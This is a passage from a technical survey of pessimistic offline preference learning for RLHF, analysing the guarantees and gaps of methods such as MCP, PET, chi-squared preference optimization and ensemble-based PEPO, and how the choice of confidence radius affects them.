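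This is a reasonable assumption for value functions f that are linear in fixed features. With the policy and the dynamics model fixed, the implied reward is linear in f, so the inner problem is a linear program unless the bounds on f are nonlinear. If f is a neural network, the inner problem is non-convex. Kang and Oh call it efficient because gradient methods can be applied to it, but that does not guarantee that those methods reach the minimum.

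Their neural version departs from the theorem in other ways too:

- It takes one gradient step on the value networks for each batch of data, then one on the policy, so neither player solves its problem.
- It has no dynamics model and uses the observed next state instead of an average over possible next states. When the dynamics are random, this noise sits inside an absolute value and inflates the penalty even for a correct value function.
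- It adds an entropy bonus and several standard stabilizing devices, and the experiments evaluate the current policy, not the mixture over all rounds.
- Its robot-control tasks have continuous actions, while the theorem's bound contains log |A|.

The average of e_t is therefore unknown in the experiments, and the weight there is a tuned constant, not one derived from K_traj.

### MCP: a worst-case model of the environment

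*Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) tries to remove the fourth power. Its algorithm, model-based conservative planning (MCP), needs no class of value functions. MCP searches jointly for the least favourable reward and dynamics model, with a separate penalty for how far each departs from its maximum-likelihood fit. The policy update is exponential, as in APPO, and the output is again a mixture over rounds.

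Neither penalty involves the policy, so the proof doesn't have to count |𝓕|^T policies. The bound in Theorem 4.1 of Wang and Zhou has a term in 1/√T and two terms in 1/√N, one for the reward and one for the dynamics. The amount of data required is therefore of order 1/ε², and the theorem holds for any comparator that the data cover.

Wang and Zhou's theorem supports a weaker claim than their description of MCP as the first method that is both provably sample-efficient and tractable under partial coverage with unknown dynamics. The theorem's dynamics term contains C_P + M_P, where C_P measures coverage of the comparator and M_P measures how much larger the model's errors are under the policies the algorithm visits than on the data. M_P can be huge if training passes through a badly covered policy, even when the comparator is well covered, so the coverage condition is stronger than single-policy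 concentrability. The prescribed penalty weight also depends on M_P, which nobody knows until the algorithm has run with some weight.

The proof also has two gaps. The first is in the reward term, where it uses a lemma stating that every reward in the class has a squared error of order κ²/N on the data. Kang and Oh state this bound only for the maximum-likelihood reward, and it cannot hold for every reward in a class that includes some far from the truth. MCP requires the bound for the worst-case reward, which the search selects because it is unfavourable.

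The second gap concerns the dynamics penalty, which compares two models' probabilities only at the next state that occurred. Suppose one model spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 next states and another over 500 of them. The models place half of the total probability differently, but their probabilities for any single state differ by only 0.001. The proof uses this small penalty as if it measured the full disagreement.

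Both gaps look repairable by APPO's argument. The repair would keep the penalty terms that the proof discards, measure the full disagreement between dynamics models, and set both weights above the comparator's coverage coefficients (times R for the dynamics). The penalties would then cancel the errors of the worst-case models on the comparator, and M_P would disappear from the bound. That would give the 1/√N rate with single-policy coverage, but setting the weights would still require knowing the coverage.

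Exact joint minimization would still be an assumption, and a more demanding one here than in APPO. The probability of a trajectory is a product of H transition probabilities, so the policy's value is not convex in the dynamics model, even when the model is tabular.

The practical version of MCP starts every inner search from the maximum-likelihood models, as in the three-response calculation above, where stopping early leaves the estimate too optimistic. It also simulates only about two steps ahead, adds a term that keeps actions close to those in the data, and returns the last policy instead of the mixture. The search for worst-case models takes 24.2 of the 33.5 minutes of training.

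Wang and Zhou tested MCP on eight simulated robot-arm tasks, with 500 and 1,000 labels for each. It beat APPO's published results in 11 of the 16 comparisons and had the better average rank. But its average success rate was lower, at 51% against 55%, mainly because it did much worse on the dial-turning task. In an ablation on one task, the policy made little progress when either penalty was removed. This suggests that the fit terms matter, but it cannot show how close the inner search came to its minimum.

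### PET: making one side of the search exact

Xu and colleagues remove one of the two searches by restricting the policies. Their method, pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), considers only the rejection-sampling policies described earlier, also called best-of-n policies. For a given reward r, no other choice from the same n responses can score higher under r. Sampling therefore solves the policy's problem exactly within this class, and a single minimization over rewards remains:

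$$\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big\{V_r\big(\pi^{(n)}_r\big)-\frac{1}{\eta N}\,\ell(r)\Big\},$$

where π_r^(n) is the best-of-n policy for r. PET starts from an ordinary reward model. In each round it samples responses, picks the best ones under the current reward, and takes a gradient step that lowers their reward relative to the reference policy while keeping the log loss low.

The theorem assumes the exact minimizer over the reward class. For linear rewards the minimization is convex, because the expected maximum of n linear functions is convex. It is not convex when the reward model is a language model, and the theorem has no term for the error from stopping the minimization early.

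A separate difficulty is that PET, like RPO, searches in min-max order. Theorem 3.3 of Xu and colleagues has no convexity condition, but a variant of the earlier three-action example shows that it needs some such condition. Suppose two candidate rewards fit the data equally well and value a safe answer at 0.9, but disagree about which of two risky answers is worth 1 and which 0. A third candidate ranks the safe answer first but fits the data too badly to be selected. The first two candidates tie, so PET may select the wrong one, and best-of-n with a large n then returns a risky answer worth 0. Best-of-n with the third reward would have returned the safe answer. That policy is well covered, but PET's gap against it is 0.9 however large N is.

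In summarization experiments, Xu and colleagues tested the kind of policy that the theorem describes. With n = 64, best-of-n beat human-written summaries in 39.2% of comparisons when it used the fine-tuned reward and in 32.0% when it used the ordinary one. The fine-tuned reward also did better at n = 16, 32 and 128, by 2.6 to 9.8 percentage points.

The theorem does not cover the PPO policy trained without a KL penalty. A best-of-64 policy has a KL divergence of at most log 64 − 63/64, or about 3.2, from its base model. The PPO policy's divergence is 114, measured from the same model at a lower sampling temperature. PET lowered the reward of responses that best-of-64 would select, but it never searched for a reward that scored the PPO policy poorly, so the fine-tuning did not directly control the error e(π̃) for that policy. The error did no visible harm here, since the policy did about as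 well as ordinary PPO with a KL penalty.

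## Can the confidence set be replaced by one whose worst case is easy to compute?

The searches in the previous section are hard because the worst-case reward has to be a neural network that fits the data. Changing the set of rewards can avoid the search. Huang and colleagues in effect enlarge the set until its worst case has a formula, while Barla and colleagues shrink it to a few trained models and find the minimum by comparing a few numbers.

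### A larger set with a formula for its worst case

Suppose the reference policy generated both responses in every pair, and let r̂ be the maximum-likelihood reward. Consider every function, inside the reward class or not, whose root-mean-square distance from r̂ on the reference policy's responses is at most ξ:

$$\mathcal B=\Big\{\,r:\ \mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(r-\hat r)^2\big]\le \xi^2\Big\}.$$

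The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how far any of these functions can lower a policy's expected reward:

$$\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r-r]=\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(\hat r-r)\Big]\le \xi\sqrt{K(\pi)},\qquad K(\pi)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

K(π) is the policy's L1 concentrability, the average density ratio from the introduction. Equality holds when r̂ − r is proportional to the density ratio, and the set contains such a function. Hence

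$$\min_{r\in\mathcal B}\mathbb E_\pi[r]=\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]-\xi\sqrt{K(\pi)}.$$

The worst reward lowers each response's score in proportion to how much more often the policy gives it than the reference policy does. If the reference policy is also the baseline, K(π) − 1 replaces K(π), and the reference policy's worst case is zero.

The set must contain the true reward. By the likelihood argument for the exact method, ξ = κ√(ζ/N) is enough, after a shift for each prompt that has no effect on relative values. The policy with the best worst case then satisfies

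$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\le 2\,\xi\sqrt{K(\pi)-1}$$

for every comparator at once, and it is never worse than the reference policy. In the same units, the exact method's bound is √3·C·ξ, and C is at most √((K − 1)/2). Enlarging the set therefore costs a factor of at least 1.6, and far more when the structure of the reward class keeps C small.

### From the square root to a chi-squared penalty

The square root contains an average over all prompts, so the objective doesn't split into separate problems for each prompt. Huang and colleagues penalize K(π) itself, which does split. This penalty is also an exact worst case, but for a penalized problem instead of a constrained one:

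$$\min_{r}\Big\{\mathbb E_\pi[r]+\frac1{4\beta}\,\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(r-\hat r)^2\big]\Big\}=\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]-\beta K(\pi).$$

This is the penalty of Liu and colleagues with squared distance from r̂ in place of the log loss. β corresponds to η/4, so a larger β means more pessimism. K(π) − 1 is the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy, so the result is ordinary RLHF with a chi-squared penalty. Huang and colleagues define this divergence with an extra factor of 1/2.

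The learned policy π̂ may exploit errors in r̂, but these can inflate its value by at most ξ√(K(π̂) − 1), while the penalty charges it β(K(π̂) − 1). The first exceeds the second by at most ξ²/(4β), however far π̂ moves from the reference policy. The gap then satisfies

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\le \beta\,(K(\pi)-1)+\xi\sqrt{K(\pi)-1}+\frac{\xi^2}{4\beta},$$

and the coverage of π̂ has dropped out.

### Why a KL penalty is too weak

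This cancellation requires a penalty that grows as fast as the square of the possible error. Suppose ξ is 0.01 and the reference policy gives some response with probability 0.0001. The fitted reward for that response can then be wrong by 1, because an error of 1 on one response in 10,000 is a root-mean-square error of 0.01.

A policy that always gives this response has K = 10,000, so with β = 0.005 the chi-squared penalty is 50. The KL penalty with the same weight is 0.005 × log(10,000), or about 0.05. Offsetting an error of 1 would require a KL weight of about 0.11, which is too strong for responses the data cover well. If the reference policy gives two responses equally often and their rewards differ by 0.1, the KL-regularized policy would choose the better one only 71% of the time. With the chi-squared penalty at β = 0.005, the policy always chooses it.

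More generally, the optimal KL-regularized policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of up to e^(R/β), while the chi-squared penalty limits the factor to about 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the two limits are about 485 million and 21.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues turn this into a single training loss, χPO, by the same substitution that produces DPO, which expresses the reward in terms of its optimal policy. With a pure chi-squared penalty the substitution fails, because the optimal policy can give low-reward responses a probability of exactly zero, and nobody can recover their rewards from that. Adding a KL term keeps every probability positive. The reward is then

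$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)+Z(x),\qquad \phi(z)=z+\log z,$$

where Z(x) depends only on the prompt and cancels in comparisons. DPO has log z in place of φ. For rare responses the logarithm dominates, while for responses the policy has made more likely the linear term dominates and enforces pessimism. The weight on the KL term can be any positive number up to 1 without changing the guarantee. The loss is

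$$\mathcal L_{\chi\text{PO}}(\pi)=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\log\sigma\!\left(\mathrm{clip}_{2R}\!\left[\beta\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_i^+\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^+\mid x_i)}\right)-\beta\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_i^-\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^-\mid x_i)}\right)\right]\right),$$

where clip moves any value outside [−2R, 2R] to the nearer end.

Fitting preferences by maximum likelihood can produce a pessimistic policy because of a lemma about implicit rewards. Any policy π with positive probabilities has the implicit reward β φ(π/π_ref), and the lemma shows that π is optimal for this reward under the mixed chi-squared and KL penalty. The fit makes the implicit reward accurate on the data, and by the lemma the policy is already optimized for it, so the argument above applies.

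The second prompt of the counterexample to DPO plus SFT, which has a safe answer and two very rare risky ones, illustrates the effect. Suppose neither risky answer appears in the data and the fit assigns a reward of 1 to the wrong one. With N = 10,000 and β = 0.01, DPO's policy gives the wrong answer almost always, while χPO's gives it about 0.24% of the time. DPO also makes every response in the data less likely than before, as researchers have observed in language models, whereas χPO makes the safe answer more likely.

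### The theorem and the choice of β

Theorem 3.1 of Huang and colleagues assumes that the policy class Π contains the optimal policy for the true reward under the mixed penalty. It also assumes that implicit reward differences never exceed some bound V. Write Λ for log(|Π|/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ, every comparator satisfies, up to a universal constant,

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\ \lesssim\ \underbrace{Ve^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{K(\pi)\Lambda}{N}}}_{\text{error on the comparator}}+\underbrace{\beta K(\pi)}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\frac{V^2e^{4R}\Lambda}{\beta N}}_{\text{overoptimization}}.$$

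These are the three terms of the earlier bound with Ve^(2R)√(Λ/N) in place of ξ. The error on the comparator comes from inaccuracy in r̂'s estimate of the comparator's reward. The bias is the penalty that would apply to the comparator, and the last term is the most that the learned policy can gain from errors in r̂.

The factor V comes from the clipping. True reward differences are at most R, so an implicit difference beyond 2R is still wrong by at least R after clipping. Pairs with such differences must therefore be rare, but before clipping each can be wrong by about V. Huang and colleagues note that one can measure and control V. If the policies come from a class of rewards between 0 and R, V is at most 2R.

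Choosing β to balance the last two terms gives a bound that grows with √K, but this requires knowing the comparator's coverage. Without that knowledge, setting β proportional to Ve^(2R)√(Λ/N) gives a bound that grows with K. In the bound for an explicit reward model, setting β = ξ/2 gives 2ξ for a comparator with K = 2 and 60.5ξ for one with K = 101, while tuning β to each comparator gives 2ξ and 20ξ. Since K is on the same scale as C², fixing β makes the bound grow with C² instead of C, the same loss as from fixing η.

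For policies derived from a reward class, Huang and colleagues prove that one value of β achieves √K against every comparator at once. Such a value exists because β can be tuned to the comparator with the highest J(π) minus its own tuned bound. The learned policy's value is then at least that of any other comparator minus that comparator's bound. But finding this β requires the true value of every policy, and Huang and colleagues do not know how to choose it from data.

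The square-root version does not require such a choice, because its only input is ξ, which depends on the reward range, the class size and N. The loss of a power therefore comes from splitting the penalty by prompt, not from enlarging the set.

### What the larger set gains and costs

χPO uses only the best fit and does not search the reward class for a worst reward. Unlike RPO, it therefore does not need that class to be convex, and it has no error from an incomplete adversarial search.

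Imperfect training matters only through the fit, because the lemma about implicit rewards holds at any point in training and policy optimization adds no separate error. If the average log loss exceeds that of the true reward by ε, then ξ² rises by κ²ε/2. In the two-feature example with R = 1 and N = 10,000, ε = 0.001 raises ξ from 0.18 to 0.21. Keeping the 1/√N rate requires ε of order 1/N, as with the penalized search, but here ε is the error in an ordinary training loss.

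The strict guarantee against the baseline weakens. For the reference policy, the bound for an explicit reward model still contains a term of ξ²/(4β), which equals ξ/2 when β = ξ/2.

A larger drawback is that K does not account for the structure of rewards. The reward class determines how accurate the fit is, but the worst case is taken over all functions, including ones outside the class. Suppose a comparator always gives correct answers and also makes 20 independent choices of phrasing, each of which the reference policy makes half the time. If phrasing has no effect on any reward in the class, these choices leave C unchanged but make both K and the number of pairs that the tuned bound requires about a million times larger. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that other methods achieve tighter coverage measures and say that their own techniques do not seem able to.

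The theorem also assumes that the data come from the reference policy. Barla and colleagues point out that this often fails, because people train small models on responses from larger proprietary ones. The penalty then measures the wrong uncertainty and can be too weak or too strong. In the three-response example, suppose the data never include c, but the reference policy gives it with probability 0.1, so always answering c has K = 10, which looks like decent coverage. If the fit happens to favour c, the policy moves toward c as β shrinks with N, so more data make the result worse. Conversely, if the data cover a good response thoroughly but the reference policy rarely gives it, the penalty suppresses it needlessly.

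The Bradley-Terry assumption affects more than the constants. When preferences need not come from a reward function, the natural goal is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy concentrability is then not enough to guarantee learning such a policy. They give two problems in which the data cover such a policy with a density ratio of at most 2, yet every method has a gap of at least 1/8 in one of them, however large N is.

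### An ensemble as the confidence set

The confidence set can be replaced with a finite ensemble of L fitted rewards. Coste and colleagues (2023) and Fisch and colleagues (2024) optimized policies against ensembles of reward models, and both found in experiments that this reduced overoptimization. A later method by Barla and colleagues, PEPO (pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimization), trains policies directly, as DPO does, and has a sample-size theorem.

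PEPO splits the preference pairs into L disjoint parts of equal size and trains one policy on each part. The disjoint parts make the members' errors independent. Suppose each member's implicit reward for a given response is too low with probability at least 1/4. Then all L members overestimate it with probability at most (3/4)^L. For the minimum to be pessimistic for every prompt and response at once, it is enough to take

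$$L=\left\lceil \tfrac72\log\frac{|\mathcal X|\,|\mathcal A|}{\delta}\right\rceil,$$

where |𝒳| is the number of prompts and |𝒜| the number of possible responses. This is the ensemble size in the theorem. With δ = 0.05 it is 15 for the three-response example and 59 for a thousand prompts with a thousand responses each. A larger ensemble is wasteful, because each member sees only N/L pairs.

The members also need a modified preference model. A pessimistic estimate should understate both the chance that a beats b and the chance that b beats a, but under Bradley-Terry the two sum to 1, so lowering one raises the other. Barla and colleagues therefore allow ties. For an implicit reward difference d and a tie weight λ,

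$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{e^{d/2}}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+\lambda},$$

and the remaining probability goes to b and to a tie. Setting λ to zero recovers Bradley-Terry. The prescribed weight shrinks as the number of comparisons between a and b grows.

For example, suppose R = 1 and a won six of eight comparisons. With the prescribed λ, the fitted model predicts that a wins 65% of the time, b wins 15% and they tie 20%. Both win probabilities are below the observed 75% and 25%. (In their appendix, Barla and colleagues put the estimate for a at 60% or less, which would be right if the loss fixed the tie probability instead of the tie weight.) But the fitted reward difference is 1.48, larger than the 1.10 that Bradley-Terry gives, so the tie model alone does not make the rewards pessimistic.

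The further pessimism comes from a term that depends on how often the data contain each response. Write π_ℓ for the policy of member ℓ. The worst-case reward is

$$r^-(x,y)=\beta\min_{\ell\le L}\log\frac{\pi_\ell(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-B\,\bar p(x,y),\qquad B=6e^{3R},$$

where p̄ is an upper bound on the tie probability and falls roughly like one over the number of times y appears with prompt x. This term also shrinks like 1/N for a well-covered response and is much larger than the discrepancy in the appendix, so a corrected proof should still establish pessimism.

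The minimum applies to each response separately, so different members can supply it for different responses. This is more pessimistic than taking the worst member for the policy as a whole, but it turns the ensemble into one reward function. No max-min problem remains, and the best KL-regularized policy for r⁻ has a formula:

$$\hat\pi(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \min_{\ell\le L}\pi_\ell(y\mid x)\;e^{-B\bar p(x,y)/\beta}.$$

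The normalizing sum runs over all possible responses, so it can't be computed for text, but rejection sampling avoids it. Suppose, leaving out the count term, that two members give responses a, b and c probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). The method draws a response from the first member and accepts it with probability equal to the smaller of the two members' probabilities for that response, divided by the first member's. It accepts 80% of draws, and the accepted responses have probabilities (0.75, 0.125, 0.125). It needs more draws when the members disagree more.

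### PEPO's guarantee

Theorem 4.1 of Barla and colleagues measures the gap in KL-regularized value, J_β(π) = J(π) − β KL(π‖π_ref). Let K_data be the average density ratio relative to the distribution that generated the responses. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every comparator and every β > 0, and leaving out logarithmic factors and powers of R,

$$J_\beta(\pi)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)\ \lesssim\ \sqrt{\frac{K_{\text{data}}(\pi)\,e^{R}\,|\mathcal X|\,|\mathcal A|^2\log(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

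The gap in true reward is larger by at most β KL(π‖π_ref). Since the bound does not grow as β shrinks, setting β = 1/√N preserves the 1/√N rate for true reward.

PEPO's bound scales with √K, the better power of coverage, and the algorithm requires neither K nor the data distribution as input, though the data distribution does appear in the bound. PEPO estimates uncertainty from how many times each response appears in the data and how much policies trained on separate parts of the data disagree. χPO instead infers uncertainty from the reference policy's probabilities.

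The factor e^R is probably too small. A response that appears in about one pair in N has a count term close to B, and the square of that term, weighted by 1/N, adds about 36e^(6R)/N to the mean squared error. The theorem's lemma bounds this error by only e^R/N, apart from the factors for the number of prompts and responses. Correcting the factor would change the constants but not the rate or the dependence on coverage.

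A more serious limitation is that the theorem covers only the tabular case, where there are finitely many prompts and responses and the method learns about each pair separately. In that case the exact method's log 𝒩 would be about |𝒳||𝒜|, so PEPO's bound is worse by a factor of |𝒜| inside the root. The theorem gives no useful guarantee for language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, the prescribed ensemble has about 3,800 members, and the |𝒜|² inside the root has more than 900 digits. Barla and colleagues describe a guarantee for general policy classes with an unknown data distribution as an open problem.

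The version for language models departs from the theorem at several points:

| Step | Theorem | Large language models |
|---|---|---|
| Members | one table of probabilities each | small trainable adapters on one shared network |
| Ensemble size | 3.5 log(\|𝒳\|\|𝒜\|/δ) | 2 to 4 |
| Count term | larger for rarely seen responses | the same constant for all responses |
| Minimum | over complete responses | usually token by token |

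Making the count term constant matters most, because a constant cancels when the probabilities are normalized, and pessimism then depends entirely on disagreement among the members. In the three-response example, no member has data on c and all start from the same reference policy, so nothing in the loss makes them disagree about c. Barla and colleagues say that without the count term they could prove only bounds whose lower-order terms still depend on all-policy coverage.

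Taking the minimum for each token makes generation faster and the estimated reward more pessimistic. Suppose one member gives the two tokens of a response probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Both give the complete response a probability of 0.09, so that is its minimum, but the product of the token minima is 0.01. Barla and colleagues still show that the token-level version underestimates rewards, but they have no bound on by how much, so the theorem does not extend to this version.

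They also tried a rejection rule based on the members' average probability minus a multiple of their standard deviation. Under the theory, the multiple should be √(L − 1) for L members, which is about 1.7 for four, but they found that 0.1 worked better.

### Faster rates for a regularized objective

PEPO's bound carries over to true reward because it does not grow as β shrinks. Several other papers report gaps that shrink like 1/N instead of 1/√N, some of them without pessimism, but their bounds for J_β contain 1/β. (They write η for 1/β.)

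For the policy π_r̂ that is optimal for a fitted reward, Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, gives the regularized gap exactly. With π*_β for the best regularized policy under the true reward,

$$J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta)-J_\beta(\pi_{\hat r})=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\hat r}\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta\big).$$

An error of e in a reward difference changes the log-odds between two responses by e/β, and for small errors the KL divergence grows with the square of that change. The regularized gap is therefore of order e²/β. Since e is of order 1/√N, the gap is of order 1/(βN).

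A policy with a regularized gap of zero can still fall short of the highest true reward. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often, their rewards differ by 0.1, and β is 0.1. The best regularized policy chooses the better response 73% of the time. Its regularized gap is zero, but its expected true reward is 0.027 below the maximum, however much data there is.

To compare the rates, suppose the regularized gap is at most A/(βN) for some constant A. For any comparator,

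$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \frac{A}{\beta N}+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

With β fixed, the last term does not shrink as N grows. The best β makes the sum 2√(A·KL/N), which is the usual 1/√N rate. With A = 10, a KL divergence of 2 and N = 10,000, this sum is 0.09. If β is instead fixed at 0.1, the regularized gap is at most 0.01, but the bound on the true reward gap is 0.21.

*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proves the 1/(βN) rate with a coverage coefficient for π*_β alone. The paper works mainly with numerical rewards and extends the result to preferences. Its method subtracts an uncertainty term from the fitted reward. The regularized gap is at most 1/β times the mean squared reward error under a policy between the learned one and π*_β. When the resulting reward estimate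 is too low everywhere, the responses with the largest errors lose probability moving from π*_β toward the learned policy. The mean squared error is therefore largest under π*_β, so only the coverage of π*_β matters.

This is weaker than single-policy concentrability for any comparator. As β shrinks, π*_β approaches the policy with the highest reward, which the data may cover badly. A small β then makes A large, even if the data cover a slightly worse comparator well.

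The lower bound of Zhao and colleagues also limits the fast rate. Reaching a gap of ε requires at least on the order of C* · min{1/(βε), 1/ε²} samples, where C* is the largest density ratio for π*_β, so the fast rate's advantage disappears when β is smaller than ε. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) shows where the rate changes for finite problems. Let M be the number of prompts times the number of responses times C*. Up to logarithmic factors, the best possible regularized gap is M/(βN) when β is above √(M/N), and √(M/N) when β is below it. The theorem of Liu and colleagues uses β = 1/√N, which is in the second range because M is at least 1.

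Results without pessimism depend on strong regularization. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) obtains the 1/N rate for Bradley-Terry preferences by optimizing the fitted reward directly. The proof bounds the ratio of every candidate optimal policy to the reference policy, and this bound is exponential in R/β. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) shows a similar dependence for an algorithm that learns action values from numerical rewards. The algorithm's sample size without pessimism contains a factor that adding pessimism removes. For one-step problems with rewards up to 1, this factor equals e^(2/β), or about 485 million at β = 0.1.

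*Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) proves a 1/N rate, with a factor of e^(m/β), for games with m players. The proof requires the data to cover every policy that one player could adopt while the others follow the reference policy. With a single player, this is all-policy coverage.

An exponential factor also rules out the conversion to a 1/√N rate for true reward. Keeping e^(cR/β)/N small, where c is a constant, requires β to be at least of order R/log N, so the bias term shrinks only like 1/log N. The counterexample of Huang and colleagues has the same rate.

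Kang studies a different measure, the true reward lost by always giving the response that the fitted reward ranks first. If every reward function in the class scores its best response above the rest by at least a fixed margin, the expected loss falls like e^(−cN), faster than any of the rates above. But the constant c depends on coverage. If two risky answers each have reference probability p and only they distinguish the candidate rewards, the data contain neither with probability about e^(−4pN). When p is 1/(2N), this probability is about 14% for any large N.

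With a chi-squared penalty, the fast rate holds without pessimism or coverage. Zhao and colleagues prove that optimizing the fitted reward minus this penalty gives a regularized gap of order Λ/(βN), where Λ is now the logarithm of the size of the reward class. They attribute this to the penalty being strong enough to keep both the learned and the optimal policy close to the reference. Converting to true reward adds a bias of βK(π). Apart from factors in V and R, these two terms match the overoptimization and bias terms in Theorem 3.1 of Huang and colleagues, and choosing β to balance them gives √(K(π)Λ/N).

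## What if the confidence radius is unknown or wrong?

Each theorem so far holds only if the user sets certain numbers correctly, and some of these depend on facts the user can't learn from any dataset. The table lists these numbers for the exact method (Zhan et al.), the fixed penalty (Liu et al.), APPO (Kang and Oh), χPO (Huang et al.) and PEPO (Barla et al.).

| Method | Prescribed input | What the user can compute | What remains unknown |
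|---|---|---|---|
| Exact max-min | ζ = constant × log(𝒩/δ) | the constant; 𝒩 for simple reward classes | a useful 𝒩 for large networks |
| Fixed penalty | η = √(24 log(𝒩/δ)/N) / (1+e^R)², β = 1/√N | β; 𝒩 for simple reward classes | R; a useful 𝒩 for large networks |
| APPO | λ above K_traj, but of the same order | a lower bound on K_traj | K_traj |
| χPO | β proportional to Ve^(2R)√(Λ/N), divided by √K to suit one comparator | V; K for a comparator one can sample from | R; a useful Λ for large networks; K for the best comparator |
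| PEPO | 3.5 log(prompts × responses/δ) members; tie weights from counts; B = 6e^(3R) | ensemble size and counts | R |

The reward range R is an assumption, and clipping a reward model's output to that range does not limit people's preferences to it. Data can show that R is too small, if one response beats another more often than σ(R) allows, but not that R is large enough, because the largest differences may involve responses that nobody compared. Overestimating R has a large downside, since assuming R = 5 when 3 would be enough makes the η of Liu and colleagues about 50 times smaller.

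Coverage is partly measurable. For a policy one can sample from, K can be estimated as an average of probability ratios, although a few huge ratios may dominate the average. K_traj is a maximum over all trajectories, so any sample gives only a lower bound.

Zhan and colleagues leave the constant in ζ unspecified, but their proof determines one. To contain the true reward with probability at least 1 − δ/2, it is enough to take

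$$\zeta=\log\frac{2e\,\mathcal N}{\delta}.$$

The size of the reward class is therefore the only real difficulty in setting the exact method's radius.

### Too small a radius

*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) describes pessimism as a trade-off that reduces overestimation but increases underestimation. One coefficient moves a method from fully naive to fully pessimistic. The confidence radius plays the same role here, but the theorem fails only if the radius is too small.

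If the radius is too small, the set may exclude the true reward. The proof then loses its first step, which is that the learned policy's true relative value V(π̂) is at least its worst case L(π̂). Let u be the amount by which L(π̂) exceeds V(π̂), or zero if it doesn't. Then

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \big[V(\pi)-L(\pi)\big]+u.$$

An incomplete search for the worst reward adds a term of the same form.

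For linear rewards with d weights and a large N, the best fit's log-likelihood exceeds the true reward's by approximately half a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom. A radius of 2, as in the three-response example, therefore excludes the true reward about 5% of the time with one weight and about 95% of the time with ten.

Exclusion doesn't always do harm. For a single policy chosen before anyone sees the data, a radius of 1.4 keeps the worst case below the true value 95% of the time, however many weights there are. The larger radius is necessary because the search uses the data to select its policy.

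The harm also depends on how often a response appears in the data. In the three-response example, the data never include c, so even a radius of zero allows c any reward, and the max-min policy still answers a. If the data included one comparison between c and a, c would have a 27% chance of winning it by luck. The best fit would then be roughly (0.5, 0, 1), and with a radius of zero the policy would always answer c and lose the whole reward range. With a radius of 2, it would answer c about 1% of the time.

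### Too large a radius

If the radius is too large, the theorem still holds, but the bound grows with √ζ and the policy moves toward the baseline. A linear example with ten weights shows how far the policy moves.

Suppose an answer's reward is a weighted sum of ten yes-or-no features, and every true weight is 0.1. The reward class allows any weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. Both answers in each pair, and the baseline, have each feature independently with probability 1/2. Take N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05.

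At most (2N + 1)^10 functions are needed to approximate every win probability in this class to within 1/(4N), so log 𝒩 is at most 99 and ζ is about 104. The log-likelihood of the best fit is typically only about 66 higher than that of a reward of zero for every answer, so the confidence set contains the zero reward. Under that reward every policy has a relative value of zero, so no policy has a positive worst-case value, and the max-min policy is the baseline.

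The baseline is worth 0.5, and a policy that always has all ten features is worth 1. The data cover that policy well, with C of about 2.2, but the max-min policy stays at the baseline until there are about 17,000 pairs.

The chi-squared approximation gives a radius of 9.2, and the resulting confidence set contains the true reward in at least roughly 95% of datasets. If the fitted weights equal the true ones, the max-min policy with this radius always has all ten features at N = 10,000. The bound is also smaller by a factor of 3.4. When features differ in importance, the policy becomes more conservative on the less important ones first as the radius grows.

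Before training any policy, a user can check whether N log 2 + ℓ(r̂) is below ζ. If it is, the confidence set contains the zero reward, and max-min optimization can do no better than return the baseline policy.

### Networks with billions of weights

For a large neural network, the same count gives a radius too large to be useful. With a billion weights and a million pairs, each weight contributes log(2N + 1), or about 14.5, so ζ is about 14.5 billion. But if R = 1, the log-likelihoods of any two reward functions differ by at most N, which is one million. The confidence set is then the whole reward class, and the labels have no effect on the policy.

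If the network can represent a constant reward, the max-min policy is again the baseline. The theorem is still true, but it guarantees only a policy no worse than the baseline. By this count, the radius stays above the largest possible difference in log-likelihood until N reaches about 25 billion. Jiang and Xie warn against treating everything in a bound except the rate as a "constant", and here the 1/√N rate is uninformative by itself.

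A sharper count of the class would help only up to a point. Suppose no response appears in more than one pair, the better response in each pair leads by 0.5, R is 1, and the network can fit every label. The best fit gives every labelled winner a lead of 1 and has an average log loss of 0.31, against 0.66 for the true reward. For the confidence set to contain the true reward, its radius ζ must then be at least about 0.35N. Since the bound depends on √(ζ/N), it doesn't shrink as N grows, however one counts the class.

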